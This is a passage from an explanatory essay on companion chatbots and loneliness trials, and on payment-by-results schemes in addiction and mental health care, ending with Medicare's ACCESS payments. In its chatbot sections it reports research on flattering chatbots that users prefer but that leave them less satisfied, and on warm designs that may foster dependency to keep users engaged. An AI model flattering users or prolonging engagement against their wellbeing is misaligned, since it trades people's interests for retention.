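The fall after watching YouTube could be due to chance. The groups had only 37 to 58 people each, so the experiment can't show that a chatbot is as good as a person. The person was also a stranger typing messages, which is a low standard for human company.

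In a larger experiment with 1,381 people, the researchers compared a warm companion chatbot with a formal assistant built on the same model. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant. People felt much more "heard" by the companion, and the researchers think this explains most of its advantage. Warmth may therefore help lonely users, even if it also keeps them talking.

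De Freitas and colleagues also tested whether the relief lasts. For a week, 314 people talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes a day, while 362 others only reported how lonely they felt. Loneliness fell by about six points on average during each conversation, and right after a conversation, the companion group was less lonely than the other group on most days. But loneliness also fell gradually over the week in both groups, and no faster in the companion group, so the experiment doesn't show that the relief builds up.

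*Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* describes a two-week trial with a similar result. Each day, 296 first-semester university students either texted with a chatbot, texted with another student, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness* reports that only those who texted with another student became less lonely. The chatbot improved students' mood right after they texted it, but at the end of the two weeks they were as lonely as those who had kept a journal.

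De Freitas objects that the paired students had met briefly in person and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. The meeting may have mattered a lot, since a fellow student could become a friend outside the study. That possibility is also a real advantage people have over chatbots.

### Adding and removing conversations

In the four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI, researchers randomly assigned the topic of conversation and whether participants typed or spoke with one of two chatbot voices. Participants became slightly less lonely on average, but they also saw less of other people. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so either change could have been due to the season.

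People with the more expressive voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those who typed. The voice users were also slightly less lonely at the end than people who typed for the same length of time. So a design that lengthens conversations doesn't always leave users worse off, at least when the difference is about two minutes a day.

*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) reports a larger trial in France that came closer to testing extra use. The researchers asked one group of adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while another group carried on as usual. The first group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and ate more dinners alone.

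*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the trial had 12,365 participants. People found the conversations pleasant, but their enjoyment was a poor guide to the effect on their lives. Fréget suggested that the conversations may have reinforced grievances or prolonged brooding, leaving people less inclined to call someone or go out.

This is the closest equivalent to the Dutch test, and the extra conversations fail it. But a trial this large can detect effects too small to matter much to any one person. Participants also talked to the chatbot because researchers asked them to. Someone who doesn't want to discuss her feelings with a chatbot may get less from it than Ruth, who opens the app because she can't sleep.

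In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead took chatbots away. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Half agreed to stop using AI assistants for two weeks and half for one day, while a browser extension blocked 36 AI services.

People who stopped using chatbots for two weeks became less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations, relative to those who didn't stop. With a difference of that size, the average person who stopped would be less lonely than about 54% of those who didn't. Those who stopped also met more people in person and felt better supported. Two weeks after the break ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Their mood and general wellbeing didn't change noticeably.

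These people mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only 3% of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection. Some said that during the break they asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues. Ruth could lose some human contact by asking ChatGPT to explain her settlement, even if she never talks to it about her feelings.

The trial compared some use with none, so it doesn't show the effect of extra use on someone who has already spent hours with a chatbot. The heaviest users gained no more from stopping than others did, though they should have gained most if every extra minute made people lonelier. People who had been using ChatGPT longest did gain more, perhaps because it had become part of more of their routines. Participants knew which group they were in, and 26% of those who stopped for only a day dropped out of the study, compared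 with 14% of the others. Both problems make such a small effect less certain.

### Wanting more and liking less

People can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less, as in some addictions. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots can have this effect. They made five versions of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, by strengthening or weakening a pattern in its internal activity. The warmest versions joked, expressed emotions and showed interest in a relationship with the user, and the coldest were formal and distant. Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

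In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to four points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. People felt sadder each week when their conversations ended, and this sadness grew faster with the warm versions. Those who had talked to a warm version were also more eager to seek AI companionship in future.

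After four weeks, people who had used the warm versions did not differ detectably from those who had used the cold ones in depression, anxiety, loneliness or general wellbeing. People who had discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who had discussed government policy. Kirk and colleagues point out that their models were general assistants with no training in therapy.

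For 23% of participants, sadness at parting from the chatbot grew while enjoyment fell, which the researchers describe as a sign of dependency. Some people would show this pattern through ordinary ups and downs, so comparing the warm and cold versions of the chatbot is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. When people also discussed emotional topics, it was one more for every 11.

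Dependency may still be too strong a word. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, and people can be sad to lose something harmless. The researchers also decided how often participants used the chatbot, so the trial doesn't show that anyone would have kept using it after they stopped enjoying it.

Even so, the result suggests that companies will overestimate how much users will like a warm personality a month later if they train a chatbot on the preferences people express after one conversation. A subscription company would eventually notice if bored users left. But if users stay because parting from the chatbot makes them sad, the company's retention figures will look healthy.

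### Chatbots built for treatment

Some chatbots are designed to treat mental health problems, so researchers can check whether users' symptoms improve. Heinz and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, tested Therabot on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Half used it for four weeks while the others waited for access. Among participants with depression, scores on a 27-point depression questionnaire fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 without it. Eight weeks after the start, they had fallen by 7.9 and 4.2 points.

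That is a large benefit, but the people on the waiting list got nothing in place of the attention that Therabot gave the others. Staff also monitored the conversations, which would be expensive for an ordinary app. Participants used Therabot for more than six hours on average, and the trial doesn't show whether three hours would have been enough or 12 better.

Simpler products have also had good results. Woebot, a chatbot with scripted exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, reduced symptoms of depression over two weeks, according to *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* (Kelly, Moore and colleagues, 2026). De Freitas cites a six-week study in which students with a companion app designed for wellbeing improved in emotional and general wellbeing, compared with students without it.

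Outside trials, few people use mental health apps for long. *Objective User Engagement With Mental Health Apps* (Baumel, Muench and colleagues, 2019) examined 93 apps and found that 3.9% of a typical app's users were still opening it after 15 days, and 3.3% after 30. A four-week programme can't do much for someone who leaves in the first week, though some users may have needed only one breathing exercise. The figures predate today's chatbots, which may hold people's attention better.

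People probably use treatment apps too little more often than too much. The company's wish to keep users is therefore mostly good for them, as a therapist's wish to keep clients is in the first couple of months. A reminder on day five might help Ruth finish a course that works, but a reminder on day 200 would need a different justification, because by then she should have recovered or tried something else.

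### Does companionship have an end point?

Companion apps may not need a final session. People don't think a friendship or a chess club has failed because it is still going after ten years. If Ruth enjoys talking to a companion every evening, she may be buying company rather than treatment. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) cites research in which users described their companions as accepting and emotionally available, and formed friendship-like bonds with them.

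Heavy use of other pastimes isn't always a bad sign either. Fang and colleagues cite research on online games in which intensely involved players were better off than lonely people who played more casually. In the formula for when to stop, the benefit of another session eventually falls to zero, but the benefit of another evening with a friend may never do so, because people keep needing company, just as they keep needing food.

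This is a good objection to treating long use as proof of harm, but it is weaker when a company sells its app as a remedy. Replika's chief executive and investors told De Freitas and colleagues that people use the app because they are lonely and that it makes them less lonely. If that is the app's purpose, it is fair to ask whether users are less lonely after a year.

Even an app that promises only company can take up more of a person's life than she wants. One way to check is to ask users, at a calm moment, how much they would like to use the app next month, and then compare their answers with their actual use. If Ruth says she wants to talk to her AI companion twice a week but does so every night, she is using it more than she said she wanted to. An outsider needs a better reason to object if she wanted to talk to it every night.

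People's choices during or just after a conversation are a poor guide to whether a chatbot leaves them better off. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried a flattering chatbot, a neutral one and one that challenged them. About 55% most wanted to continue with the flattering one, often because they felt it understood them. But in a separate three-week trial with 1,364 people, users of the flattering chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real-life conversations than users of the neutral one (5.5 compared with 5.7 on a seven-point scale), though they spent just as much time with other people.

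People who take a break from AI may overestimate how much they cut back afterwards. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who had stopped using AI for two weeks later reported using it less than the comparison group did. But the usage records that some participants shared showed no clear difference between the groups.

Another reply to the objection is that a chatbot can displace human contact. A user may be content with this, but her friends also lose her company, and they had no say. To test for displacement, researchers need to record how often people see others, or how many meals they eat alone, and compare groups randomly assigned to more or less chatbot use. A loneliness questionnaire isn't enough, because someone might feel less lonely while seeing fewer people.

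The French and American trials both found signs that chatbot use displaces contact with other people. But a housebound person with no visitors has little contact to lose. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness. The programme had no comparison group, so it is weak evidence, but a result from ChatGPT users who have colleagues and families doesn't refute it.

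Distress on leaving could also suggest that something has gone wrong, especially if the app uses guilt or curiosity to delay a goodbye. But people also grieve when a good friend moves away, so distress alone doesn't show that the app was bad for them. Researchers would need to measure how much people still enjoyed the app and benefited from it before they left, how upset they were, and how they felt some weeks later. These measurements would help distinguish sadness that fades after a rewarding year from distress that brings someone back to an app she no longer likes.

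Kelly and colleagues compare the loss of a chatbot with the end of therapy, where therapist and client ideally agree on a date, review the client's progress and plan how the client will cope alone. A chatbot can disappear overnight when a company closes it, or an update can change its personality. Some Replika users mourned such a change after the company removed intimate features. Distress after an abrupt loss may therefore be due as much to how the relationship ended as to the user's overdependence on the chatbot.

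## What happens when therapists and clinics are paid for results?

Outcome-based payment, known in England as payment by results, depends on whether the client improves, unlike a fee per session or a case rate. It has often changed what clinics do and record, but has seldom made clients clearly better off. When eight English areas introduced it for drug treatment, fewer people finished treatment.

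In theory, paying for results should do better than that. Suppose an insurer could measure how much each session helped Ruth and paid her therapist exactly that amount. The rule for when to stop would become (1 + a) · B′(x) = a · c, because the therapist would gain from Ruth's improvement twice, once by caring about her and once in pay. With the earlier figures, a therapist who gives profit half the weight of Ruth's benefit would stop after 18 sessions, and one who gives it double the weight would stop after 16. If they were instead paid $150 a session, they would overtreat her, continuing to 22 and 28 sessions respectively.

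But nobody can observe B, so the insurer has to pay for something it can count, such as a questionnaire score or a discharge form. A clinic can sometimes change those measures without changing how Ruth feels.

### England's drug recovery pilots

*'Payment by results' for drug misuse treatment gets mixed reception* (Medical Xpress, 2017) explains that England had traditionally paid drug treatment agencies according to how many people they treated. From April 2012 to March 2014, eight areas paid them by results instead. Every scheme had to reward progress towards abstinence, less offending, and better health and wellbeing. Results determined the whole payment in three areas, 20% to 30% of it in four, and 10% in one. The largest rewards were usually for clients who completed treatment and did not come back.

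Jones, Pierce and colleagues (2017), in *Does paying service providers by results improve recovery outcomes for drug misusers*, examined 303,116 courses of treatment from the two years before and the two years after the scheme began. They compared the change in the pilot areas with the change in the other 143 areas, so that they would not mistake a national trend for an effect of the scheme.

| Outcome | Pilot areas, before and during | Other areas, before and during | Odds ratio |
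|---|---|---|---|
| Started treatment after first contact | 98.1% → 92.0% | 98.0% → 98.6% | 0.17 |
| Waited less than three weeks | 95.8% → 92.8% | 94.7% → 94.9% | 0.36 |
| Completed treatment within 12 months | 34.0% → 24.5% | 27.5% → 28.9% | 0.60 |
| Completed within six months and stayed away for a year | 19.7% → 14.0% | 15.7% → 17.5% | 0.63 |
| Left without a planned discharge | 38.9% → 46.6% | 41.3% → 40.9% | 1.25 |
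| Stayed away for a year, among those who completed within six months | 81.9% → 90.0% | 85.1% → 85.9% | 2.33 |
| No illicit drugs or alcohol at latest review in treatment | 21.9% → 27.4% | 22.6% → 22.0% | 1.50 |
| Not injecting at latest review in treatment | 84.9% → 84.2% | 87.2% → 85.6% | 1.32 |

The odds of completing treatment are the number of people who complete it divided by the number who don't. In the pilot areas these odds fell by 37%, from 0.51 to 0.32, while elsewhere they rose by 7%. Dividing the two changes (0.63 by 1.07) gives an odds ratio of 0.59, or 0.60 after adjusting for clients' drug use and circumstances. A ratio below 1 means that the outcome became less common in the pilot areas relative to the rest of the country. Jones and colleagues found no clear effect on deaths from drug poisoning, on theft and similar crimes, or on housing problems.

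The most alarming ratio in the table, 0.17 for starting treatment, came from a single area, and the effect disappeared when the researchers left that area out. The longer waits probably had a cause common to all the pilot areas, each of which set up a unit to assess new clients and set the price of treating them according to how complex their problems were. This pricing should have protected services that took on difficult cases, but the assessment added an extra appointment before treatment.

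Jones and colleagues suggest that completions fell because services became stricter about discharge. Much of the money depended on clients not coming back, so a service had good reason not to record a completion until relapse seemed unlikely. This would also explain why people who did complete treatment were less likely to return. If so, a scheme meant to reward recovery also gave services a reason to keep people longer, much as a fee per session does.

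A few more months of support may be worthwhile for someone who has just stopped using heroin. But some people will leave before the service is ready to discharge them, which may be one reason unplanned departures rose. The stricter standard also didn't raise the total number of lasting recoveries, at least during the period studied. The share of clients who completed treatment within six months and didn't return for a year fell from about 20% to 14%.

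The rise in abstinence may be real, but clients reported it themselves at reviews during treatment, and their answers could affect what the service earned. Jones and colleagues point out that progress may be easier to achieve, or at least to measure, in people who are still in treatment. Rewards for progress during treatment may therefore have conflicted with rewards for finishing it. The improvement in injecting was no longer statistically clear when the researchers looked at the second year alone.

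Services in the pilot areas seem to have taken on a larger share of clients who were unlikely to produce a paid result, although critics had expected them to avoid such clients. The share of clients who used opiates rose from 62% to 64% in the pilot areas and fell from 66% to 63% elsewhere, and the share receiving mental health care also rose faster in the pilot areas. Higher prices for complex clients may have removed the reason to avoid them. The higher prices may also have encouraged assessors to record more problems, especially in the three areas where the assessment unit was not independent of the treatment services.

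Start-up problems don't explain the results. *The impact of paying treatment providers for outcomes* (2015), an earlier analysis of the first year, found a smaller fall in completions (1.3 percentage points) and a rise in people declining to continue. When Jones and colleagues analysed the second year separately, the odds ratio for completion was still 0.60. It was also 0.60 when they compared the pilots only with areas that had volunteered for the scheme but not won a place. They couldn't tell whether the areas where the whole payment depended on results did worse than the one where only 10% did, because each area had too few clients.

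Andrew Jones called the findings "something of a mixed bag". That is a fair description of the outcomes as a whole, but it is somewhat generous to the scheme because the government had specifically asked the pilot areas to raise completion rates.

### Two contracts in Maine

The US state of Maine has tried this kind of contract twice. In the early 1990s, it began to review each publicly funded addiction agency's performance every year, and could give the agency a better or worse contract for the next year as a result. Commons, McGuire and Riordan (1997) compared agencies' records from before and after the change. After it, more clients were abstinent or using less, and clients were coping better socially. Agencies that relied heavily on state money also came closer to delivering the amount of treatment they had promised, but they did no better at serving the groups that the state considered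 hardest to treat.

The agencies supplied the admission and discharge records behind these gains. Carlo, Benson and colleagues (2020) reviewed 17 American payment schemes in *Association of Alternative Payment and Delivery Models With Outcomes for Mental Health*. They cite two later evaluations which found that gaming, or falsifying results to get paid, had increased under the Maine contract. Some of the early improvement may therefore not have been real.

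Some of it may also have come from a change in who received treatment. Shen (2003) compared outpatients funded by the state's addiction office, whose results counted under the contract, with outpatients covered by Medicaid. After the contract began, the share of clients in the most severe group fell by 7% among the office's clients and rose by 2% among Medicaid clients. An agency that treats fewer severe cases will report better results even if its treatment has not improved.

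Shen's finding doesn't prove that agencies turned sick people away, because some of the severe clients missing from outpatient programmes may have been in more suitable ones. Carlo and colleagues describe another evaluation of the same contract, which found that agencies referred more clients elsewhere and that clients were better matched to their treatment. When an agency's income doesn't depend on results, it loses no money by keeping a client whom a more intensive programme would help more. Under the new contract, keeping that client could cost it money. Dumping a client and making a sensible referral look much the same to the agency, and both improve its figures.

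Maine introduced a very different contract in the 2008 financial year.

| | Early 1990s contract | Contract from 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| What counted | Clients' drug use and social functioning, amount of treatment delivered, service to harder-to-treat groups | Amount of treatment delivered, waiting times, attendance |
| How often the state reviewed it | Yearly | Quarterly |
| What an agency could gain or lose | Better or worse terms in the next contract | Up to 9% of each quarter's payment |
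| Severe clients | Became rarer among outpatients | No sign of selection |

*Access & Retention In Treatment*, a presentation by Frazier, one of the state's treatment managers, gives the details. An agency gained 5% if it delivered more treatment than it had agreed to, and lost 5% if it delivered less than 90% of the agreed amount. Four other measures were worth 1% each. Two measured how quickly a new client got a first meeting and a first treatment session. For ordinary outpatient programmes, the other two required at least half of clients to stay for four sessions, with a bonus at 65%, and at least 30% to stay for 90 days, with a bonus at 40%.

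In effect, Maine was now paying partly for retention rather than for recovery, because many people leave addiction treatment after a few sessions and do badly. A client who kept drinking but turned up for 90 days now counted as a success, so agencies had less reason to avoid difficult clients. They still had some reason, because clients with severe addictions were more likely to leave early, but little money was at stake. In the first year the state could have paid $238,099 in bonuses. After penalties it paid a net $44,839, or 1.3% of the agencies' basic funding. Maine changed the measures, the timing and the sums together, so nobody can tell which change ended the selection.

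The contract also failed to do what Maine wanted. *Effectiveness of value-based purchasing for substance use treatment engagement and retention* (Reif, Stewart and colleagues, 2021) compared agencies under the contract with licensed agencies outside it. In ordinary outpatient programmes, the contract made no clear difference to how many clients reached four sessions, and the share who stayed 90 days fell by 4.6 percentage points relative to the other agencies. In intensive programmes, four-day attendance rose by 5.5 points relative to the other agencies, but only because it had declined at those agencies. Waiting times did not improve relative to the other agencies either.

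Recovery Research Institute's *Implementing financial incentives and penalties to clinics based on patient retention benchmarks* gives some reasons. The reward came months after the work that earned it. It went to the agency, but the counsellors who decided whether to phone clients after a missed appointment might never see the money. Clinics also can't control much of what makes people leave, such as being young or having a more severe addiction.

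### Bonuses and penalties in randomised trials

Paying the therapist directly and promptly should overcome some of these problems. In *The Reinforcing Therapist Performance (RTP) experiment*, Garner, Godley and colleagues (2010) described a trial to test this at 29 American organisations that were introducing a behavioural treatment for teenagers with drug or alcohol problems. All the therapists received the same training and coaching, and those at 14 randomly chosen organisations could also earn bonuses.

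A therapist earned $200 for each patient who received at least 10 of 12 specified parts of the treatment within 14 weeks, over at least seven sessions. In earlier research, teenagers who had received about that much were more likely to recover. Therapists also earned $50 for each month in which a trained rater listened to a randomly chosen recording and judged that they had delivered part of the treatment competently. To qualify, they had to submit at least 80% of their recordings, so they couldn't send in only their best sessions.

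The bonuses made therapists more likely to show competence in a given month (24.0%, compared with 8.9% for therapists without bonuses) and made patients more likely to receive the full amount of treatment (17.3%, compared with 2.5%). But patients in the two groups were about equally likely to be in remission at the end.

One reason may be that even with bonuses, more than four in five patients did not get the full treatment. Garner, Lwin and colleagues (2018), in *Pay-for-performance as a cost-effective implementation strategy*, estimated that patients who did get it were abstinent on about 15 more days in every 100 than those who did not. If the bonuses brought the full treatment to an extra 15 patients in 100, they would have raised abstinence across all patients by only about two days in 100, a difference that could easily have gone undetected in the trial. Even that estimate may be too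 high, because teenagers who attend seven or more sessions are probably already keener to stop using drugs.

The 2018 paper nevertheless reports that bonuses raised days of abstinence by 325% for an extra cost of 5%. The researchers calculated the rise in abstinence by taking the increase in patients who received the full treatment, also 325%, and multiplying it by the benefit they estimated for each such patient. They did not compare abstinence in the two groups, so the figure depends on that estimate being right and is not separate evidence that patients recovered.

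The bonuses may instead have rewarded the wrong things. The Mental Elf, a website that reviews mental health research, suggested that measures of how well therapists deliver a treatment may miss part of what helps patients. Garner and his co-authors had argued that patients in both groups did better than usual, which left less room for the bonuses to help.

A newer trial had a similar outcome at 26 organisations that serve people with HIV (Garner, Tueller and colleagues, 2024, *Testing the incremental effectiveness of pay-for-performance to improve implementation*). Staff learned to use a single conversation of 15 to 30 minutes to help clients find their own reasons to cut down on drugs or alcohol. At about half of the organisations, staff earned $10 for each conversation and another $10 if software scored the recording highly enough. These staff held many more conversations, but their clients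 used drugs or alcohol on about as many days as other clients did. Their clients' anxiety fell much more than that of other clients. That effect is surprisingly large for one short conversation, and the trial ended early, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

Both trials rewarded the delivery of treatment. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of a Pay-for-Performance Initiative to Reduce Costs* tested payment for a result, but that result was lower costs rather than recovery. Between 2016 and 2022, Santa Clara County in California enrolled 652 adults with a high need for psychiatric care, most of whom had a bipolar or psychotic disorder. About half, chosen at random, went to the county's usual service. The others went to a contractor that offered a similar level of care. The contractor faced penalties if its patients used more 24-hour psychiatric care than similar patients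 had in the past, and earned rewards if they used less.

Over three years the cost of 24-hour care did not differ between the groups. Fewer patients used such care over time across the whole sample, not just among the contractor's patients. People often enter a programme like this after a crisis, so their need for care may fall even without the programme. Without the comparison group, the county might have credited the contractor with the decline. An ordinary contract has no comparison group, so it can easily reward a provider for improvements that would have happened anyway.

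### What counts as getting better?

Payers who want to reward recovery from depression or anxiety usually use two questionnaires, the PHQ-9 and the GAD-7. The PHQ-9 has nine questions about symptoms of depression, such as how often in the past two weeks the patient has slept badly or felt hopeless. Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so the total ranges from 0 to 27. The GAD-7 has seven questions about anxiety, scored the same way, so its total ranges from 0 to 21. Patients fill in both themselves, so the scores are harder for a therapist to inflate than the GAF scores that Dutch providers gave their own patients.

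The payer still has to decide which change in the scores counts as success. Under England's "recovery" rule, a patient counts as recovered if they start with a PHQ-9 score of at least 10 or a GAD-7 score of at least 8, and finish below both cut-offs. A rule based on "reliable change" requires the scores to fall by more than measurement error could explain, regardless of the cut-offs. Researchers have put this threshold at 6 points on the PHQ-9 and 5 on the GAD-7.

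Suppose Ruth's GAD-7 score falls from 8 to 7 while her PHQ-9 score stays at 9. She counts as recovered, although she may have felt no different when she filled in the second questionnaire. Another patient's PHQ-9 score falls from 24 to 12 and his GAD-7 score from 18 to 10. His life may have changed completely, but he doesn't count as recovered. If the measure were reliable change instead, his treatment would count as a success and Ruth's would not.

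Researchers applied both rules to the records of 7,064 patients whom one English talking therapy service had treated between 2009 and early 2012. A patient counted as a success under a rule only if they met it on both questionnaires. The researchers excluded patients whose starting scores were too low for them to succeed.

| Score at the start | Success under "recovery" | Success under "reliable change" |
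|---|---|---|
| Mild depression (PHQ-9 of 5 to 9) | 61.5% | 21.1% |
| Moderate depression (10 to 14) | 48.6% | 34.4% |
| Moderately severe depression (15 to 19) | 35.3% | 41.1% |
| Severe depression (20 to 27) | 22.9% | 40.6% |
| Mild anxiety (GAD-7 of 5 to 10) | 55.7% | 23.2% |
| Moderate anxiety (11 to 15) | 41.9% | 38.2% |
| Severe anxiety (16 to 21) | 27.6% | 42.2% |

The treatment and the service are the same in both columns, yet the order is almost reversed. People with mild scores need only a small drop to cross the cut-off for recovery, but they have little room to improve by six points. People with severe scores have plenty of room to improve by six points, but they need a large drop to count as recovered.

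Suppose a clinic receives £1,000 for each success and has one free place. Under the recovery rule, it can expect £615 from a patient with mild depression and £229 from one with severe depression. Under the reliable change rule, it can expect £211 from the patient with mild depression and £406 from the one with severe depression. By choosing a definition of success, the payer therefore decides, perhaps without noticing, which patient would earn the clinic more.

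A payer could correct this by paying more for recoveries from severe depression. Under the recovery rule, a price of about £2,700 per recovery would make the two patients equally valuable to the clinic if they cost the same to treat. The severe case probably needs more sessions, so the price would have to be higher. But the clinic would then gain if patients filled in the first questionnaire on a bad day, because a higher starting score could raise the price paid for their recovery.

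England's payment rules for these services combined the two definitions. From April 2018, part of a service's income depended on results, and half of that part depended on patients' scores. A service earned nothing from that half for a patient who had not reliably improved. For a patient who had, it earned the full amount if the patient had also crossed the cut-off, and otherwise a share that depended on how far the patient had moved towards it. The researchers who compared the two definitions thought the combined rule would favour severe patients. It would stop a service from earning money on a one-point fall like Ruth's. But severe patients were still less likely to earn a service the full amount, so it isn't clear which patients were worth more. The records also date from before the scheme, so they show the incentive but not how services responded to it.

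Whichever definition the payer chooses, a clinic can still improve its figures by selecting patients who have jobs and are likely to attend their appointments. Among patients with jobs, 46% recovered and 43% changed reliably, compared with 29% on both measures among people on long-term sick leave. Among patients who attended more than three-quarters of their appointments, 58% recovered, compared with 15% of those who attended less than a quarter.

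Marshall Goldsmith openly turns down executives who don't want to change, but a clinic can select for likely successes without anyone deciding to. Staff may be slightly more likely to extend treatment for patients who seem close to success, or to suggest another service to those who don't. If the habits that bring in money persist and the others fade, the mix of patients can change over several years without anyone setting a policy or feeling they did something wrong.

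A cut-off also affects when treatment ends. If Ruth's GAD-7 score is 8 this week, one more session might bring it to 7 and earn the clinic its payment, just as a few more minutes could qualify a Dutch provider for the next fee. Once she reaches 7, another session earns nothing and risks a worse final score. The clinic then has a clear reason to end treatment, which it never has under fee-for-service. Whether that is the right moment for Ruth depends on how steady her improvement is, which the clinic can't judge from a single questionnaire.

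### When outcome-based payment works better

Paying providers for performance has changed the care they give more often than it has changed patients' health. Carlo and colleagues found that the process of care improved in 12 of the 15 schemes where evaluators measured it, and patients' health improved in three of the five where evaluators measured that. Evaluators checked for gaming or selection in only eight of the 17 schemes, so some of the improvements may be less reliable than they appear.

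Three of the schemes had better health results. In Garner's trial with teenagers, the gain in abstinence came from a calculation, and in Maine's first contract, the agencies reported the gains themselves. The evidence from the third, a network of community clinics in Washington State, is more convincing. After the clinics' pay began to depend partly on performance, patients were more likely to receive a timely follow-up, fill in the PHQ-9 and have their case reviewed by a psychiatrist. Their depression also improved faster. But the payment wasn't randomly assigned, and Carlo and colleagues list a significant result for selection or gaming there too, so a different mix of patients may account for part of the gain.

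Payment works better when it is tied to things a provider can control. The clinics in Washington could choose to phone a patient or ask a psychiatrist for advice, but a drug service can't control whether a former client relapses ten months later. Paying for an action helps patients only if the action itself helps them. Good evidence supported close follow-up for depression, while ninety days of attendance in Maine was a weaker indicator of recovery.

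From 2002, Delaware also paid outpatient addiction programmes for things they could influence, such as filling their places and keeping clients active in treatment. Garner and colleagues report that programmes used 54% of their capacity in 2001 and 95% in 2006, while the share of clients who took an active part rose from 53% to 70%. Clients seemed to become more severely ill over the same period, so the programmes are unlikely to have achieved this by choosing easier clients. The evaluations measured attendance, waiting times and length of stay, so it is unknown how many clients recovered.

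Bonuses also work better when they go promptly to the person who does the work. Garner's therapists received their bonuses monthly and changed what they did, while most of Maine's agencies, which waited for a quarterly adjustment, did not. The trial's bonuses were also hard to earn dishonestly, since someone outside the organisation checked the recordings, and a second rater agreed with the first 95% of the time. Verifying that one patient had received the full treatment took about an hour and a half of staff time, which cost $44 on top of the $200 bonus.

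Even a well-targeted bonus tends to improve the result it rewards and little else. At one American addiction service, counsellors could earn $100 when a client attended at least five sessions. More clients reached five, but the number who completed the intended twelve did not clearly rise.

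## Can chatbot companies be paid for results?

In July 2026 Medicare, the American public insurer, began to pay for digital treatment of depression and anxiety partly according to results. It has accepted several companies that make therapy chatbots. A similar contract would be much harder to write for companion apps and general assistants, because they rarely have an insurer paying for them or an agreed result, and checking the result could cost more than the service.

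### How Medicare pays $180 a year

ACCESS, short for Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions, is a ten-year experiment in treating chronic conditions with apps, connected devices and remote appointments. One of its four tracks covers depression and anxiety. Sutton and Shiff (2025), two officials at the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, explained the reasoning in *Improving ACCESS to Technology-Supported Care with Outcome-Aligned Payments*. They argued that paying for activities can limit innovation and increase costs, while paying for outcomes lets organisations choose how to treat people.

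CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* prices this track at $180 per patient for the first 12 months and $90 for a follow-on year. Medicare pays 80% of the first year's price, or $144, and the patient owes the other $36. An organisation may waive the patient's share if it does so for everyone. Counsel Health (2026), a company that plans to join in early 2027, advertises care at no out-of-pocket cost.

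Medicare pays half of its $144 in monthly instalments of $12 over the first six months and withholds the other $72 until the year has ended and the results are available, according to CMS's *Financial Structure and Clinical Performance Webinar* (2026). The law firm ArentFox Schiff's guide, *CMS ACCESS Model Update*, instead describes Medicare withholding half of each instalment all year. The total is the same, but the company gets its guaranteed half sooner under CMS's schedule. In the follow-on year, Medicare pays $36 in instalments and withholds another $36.

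The results come from the PHQ-9 and GAD-7, the questionnaires on depression and anxiety that English services also use.

| Score at the start | Target |
|---|---|
| PHQ-9 of 10 or more | A fall of at least 5 points |
| PHQ-9 below 10 | A final score still below 10 |
| GAD-7 of 10 or more | A fall of at least 4 points |
| GAD-7 below 10 | A final score still below 10 |

To enter the first year, a patient needs a score of at least 10 on either the GAD-7, which measures anxiety, or the PHQ-9, which measures depression. She counts as a success only if she meets the target on both and the company submits every required questionnaire on time. Suppose Ruth were on Medicare and started with 12 on the GAD-7 and 9 on the PHQ-9. If her anxiety score fell to 5 but her depression score rose to 10, she would count as a failure.

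The PHQ-9 target is one point below the change that researchers consider larger than measurement error, so some successes will only reflect that error. The patient must also say whether she feels better or worse overall since treatment began, but she can answer "very much worse" and still count as a success.

Because the targets depend on where each patient starts, a company has less reason to avoid severe cases than it would under a fixed cut-off for recovery. CMS gives this as a reason for the design.

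### What a company earns on 1,000 patients

A company receives everything Medicare withheld if at least half of its patients succeed. Patients who leave or stop answering count as failures, while those who move out of the area or lose eligibility don't count.

If fewer than half succeed, Medicare cuts the payment. HFMA, an association of healthcare finance managers, gives the cut as 1 − (success rate ÷ 50%), up to a maximum of 50%, in its *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Summary*. It is unclear whether the cut applies to Medicare's whole $144 or only to the withheld $72. The whole amount seems more likely, because the maximum cut would then equal the $72 withheld.

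| Successes among 1,000 patients | Medicare pays, if the cut applies to the whole $144 | Medicare pays, if it applies only to the withheld $72 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 or more | $144,000 | $144,000 |
| 400 | $115,200 | $129,600 |
| 300 | $86,400 | $115,200 |
| 250 or fewer | $72,000 | $108,000 |

These figures are for the first year and assume that the company bills for all 12 months. The patients' share totals $36,000. A company that collects it would earn $180,000 if it meets the target and, on the more likely reading, $108,000 if it falls far short.

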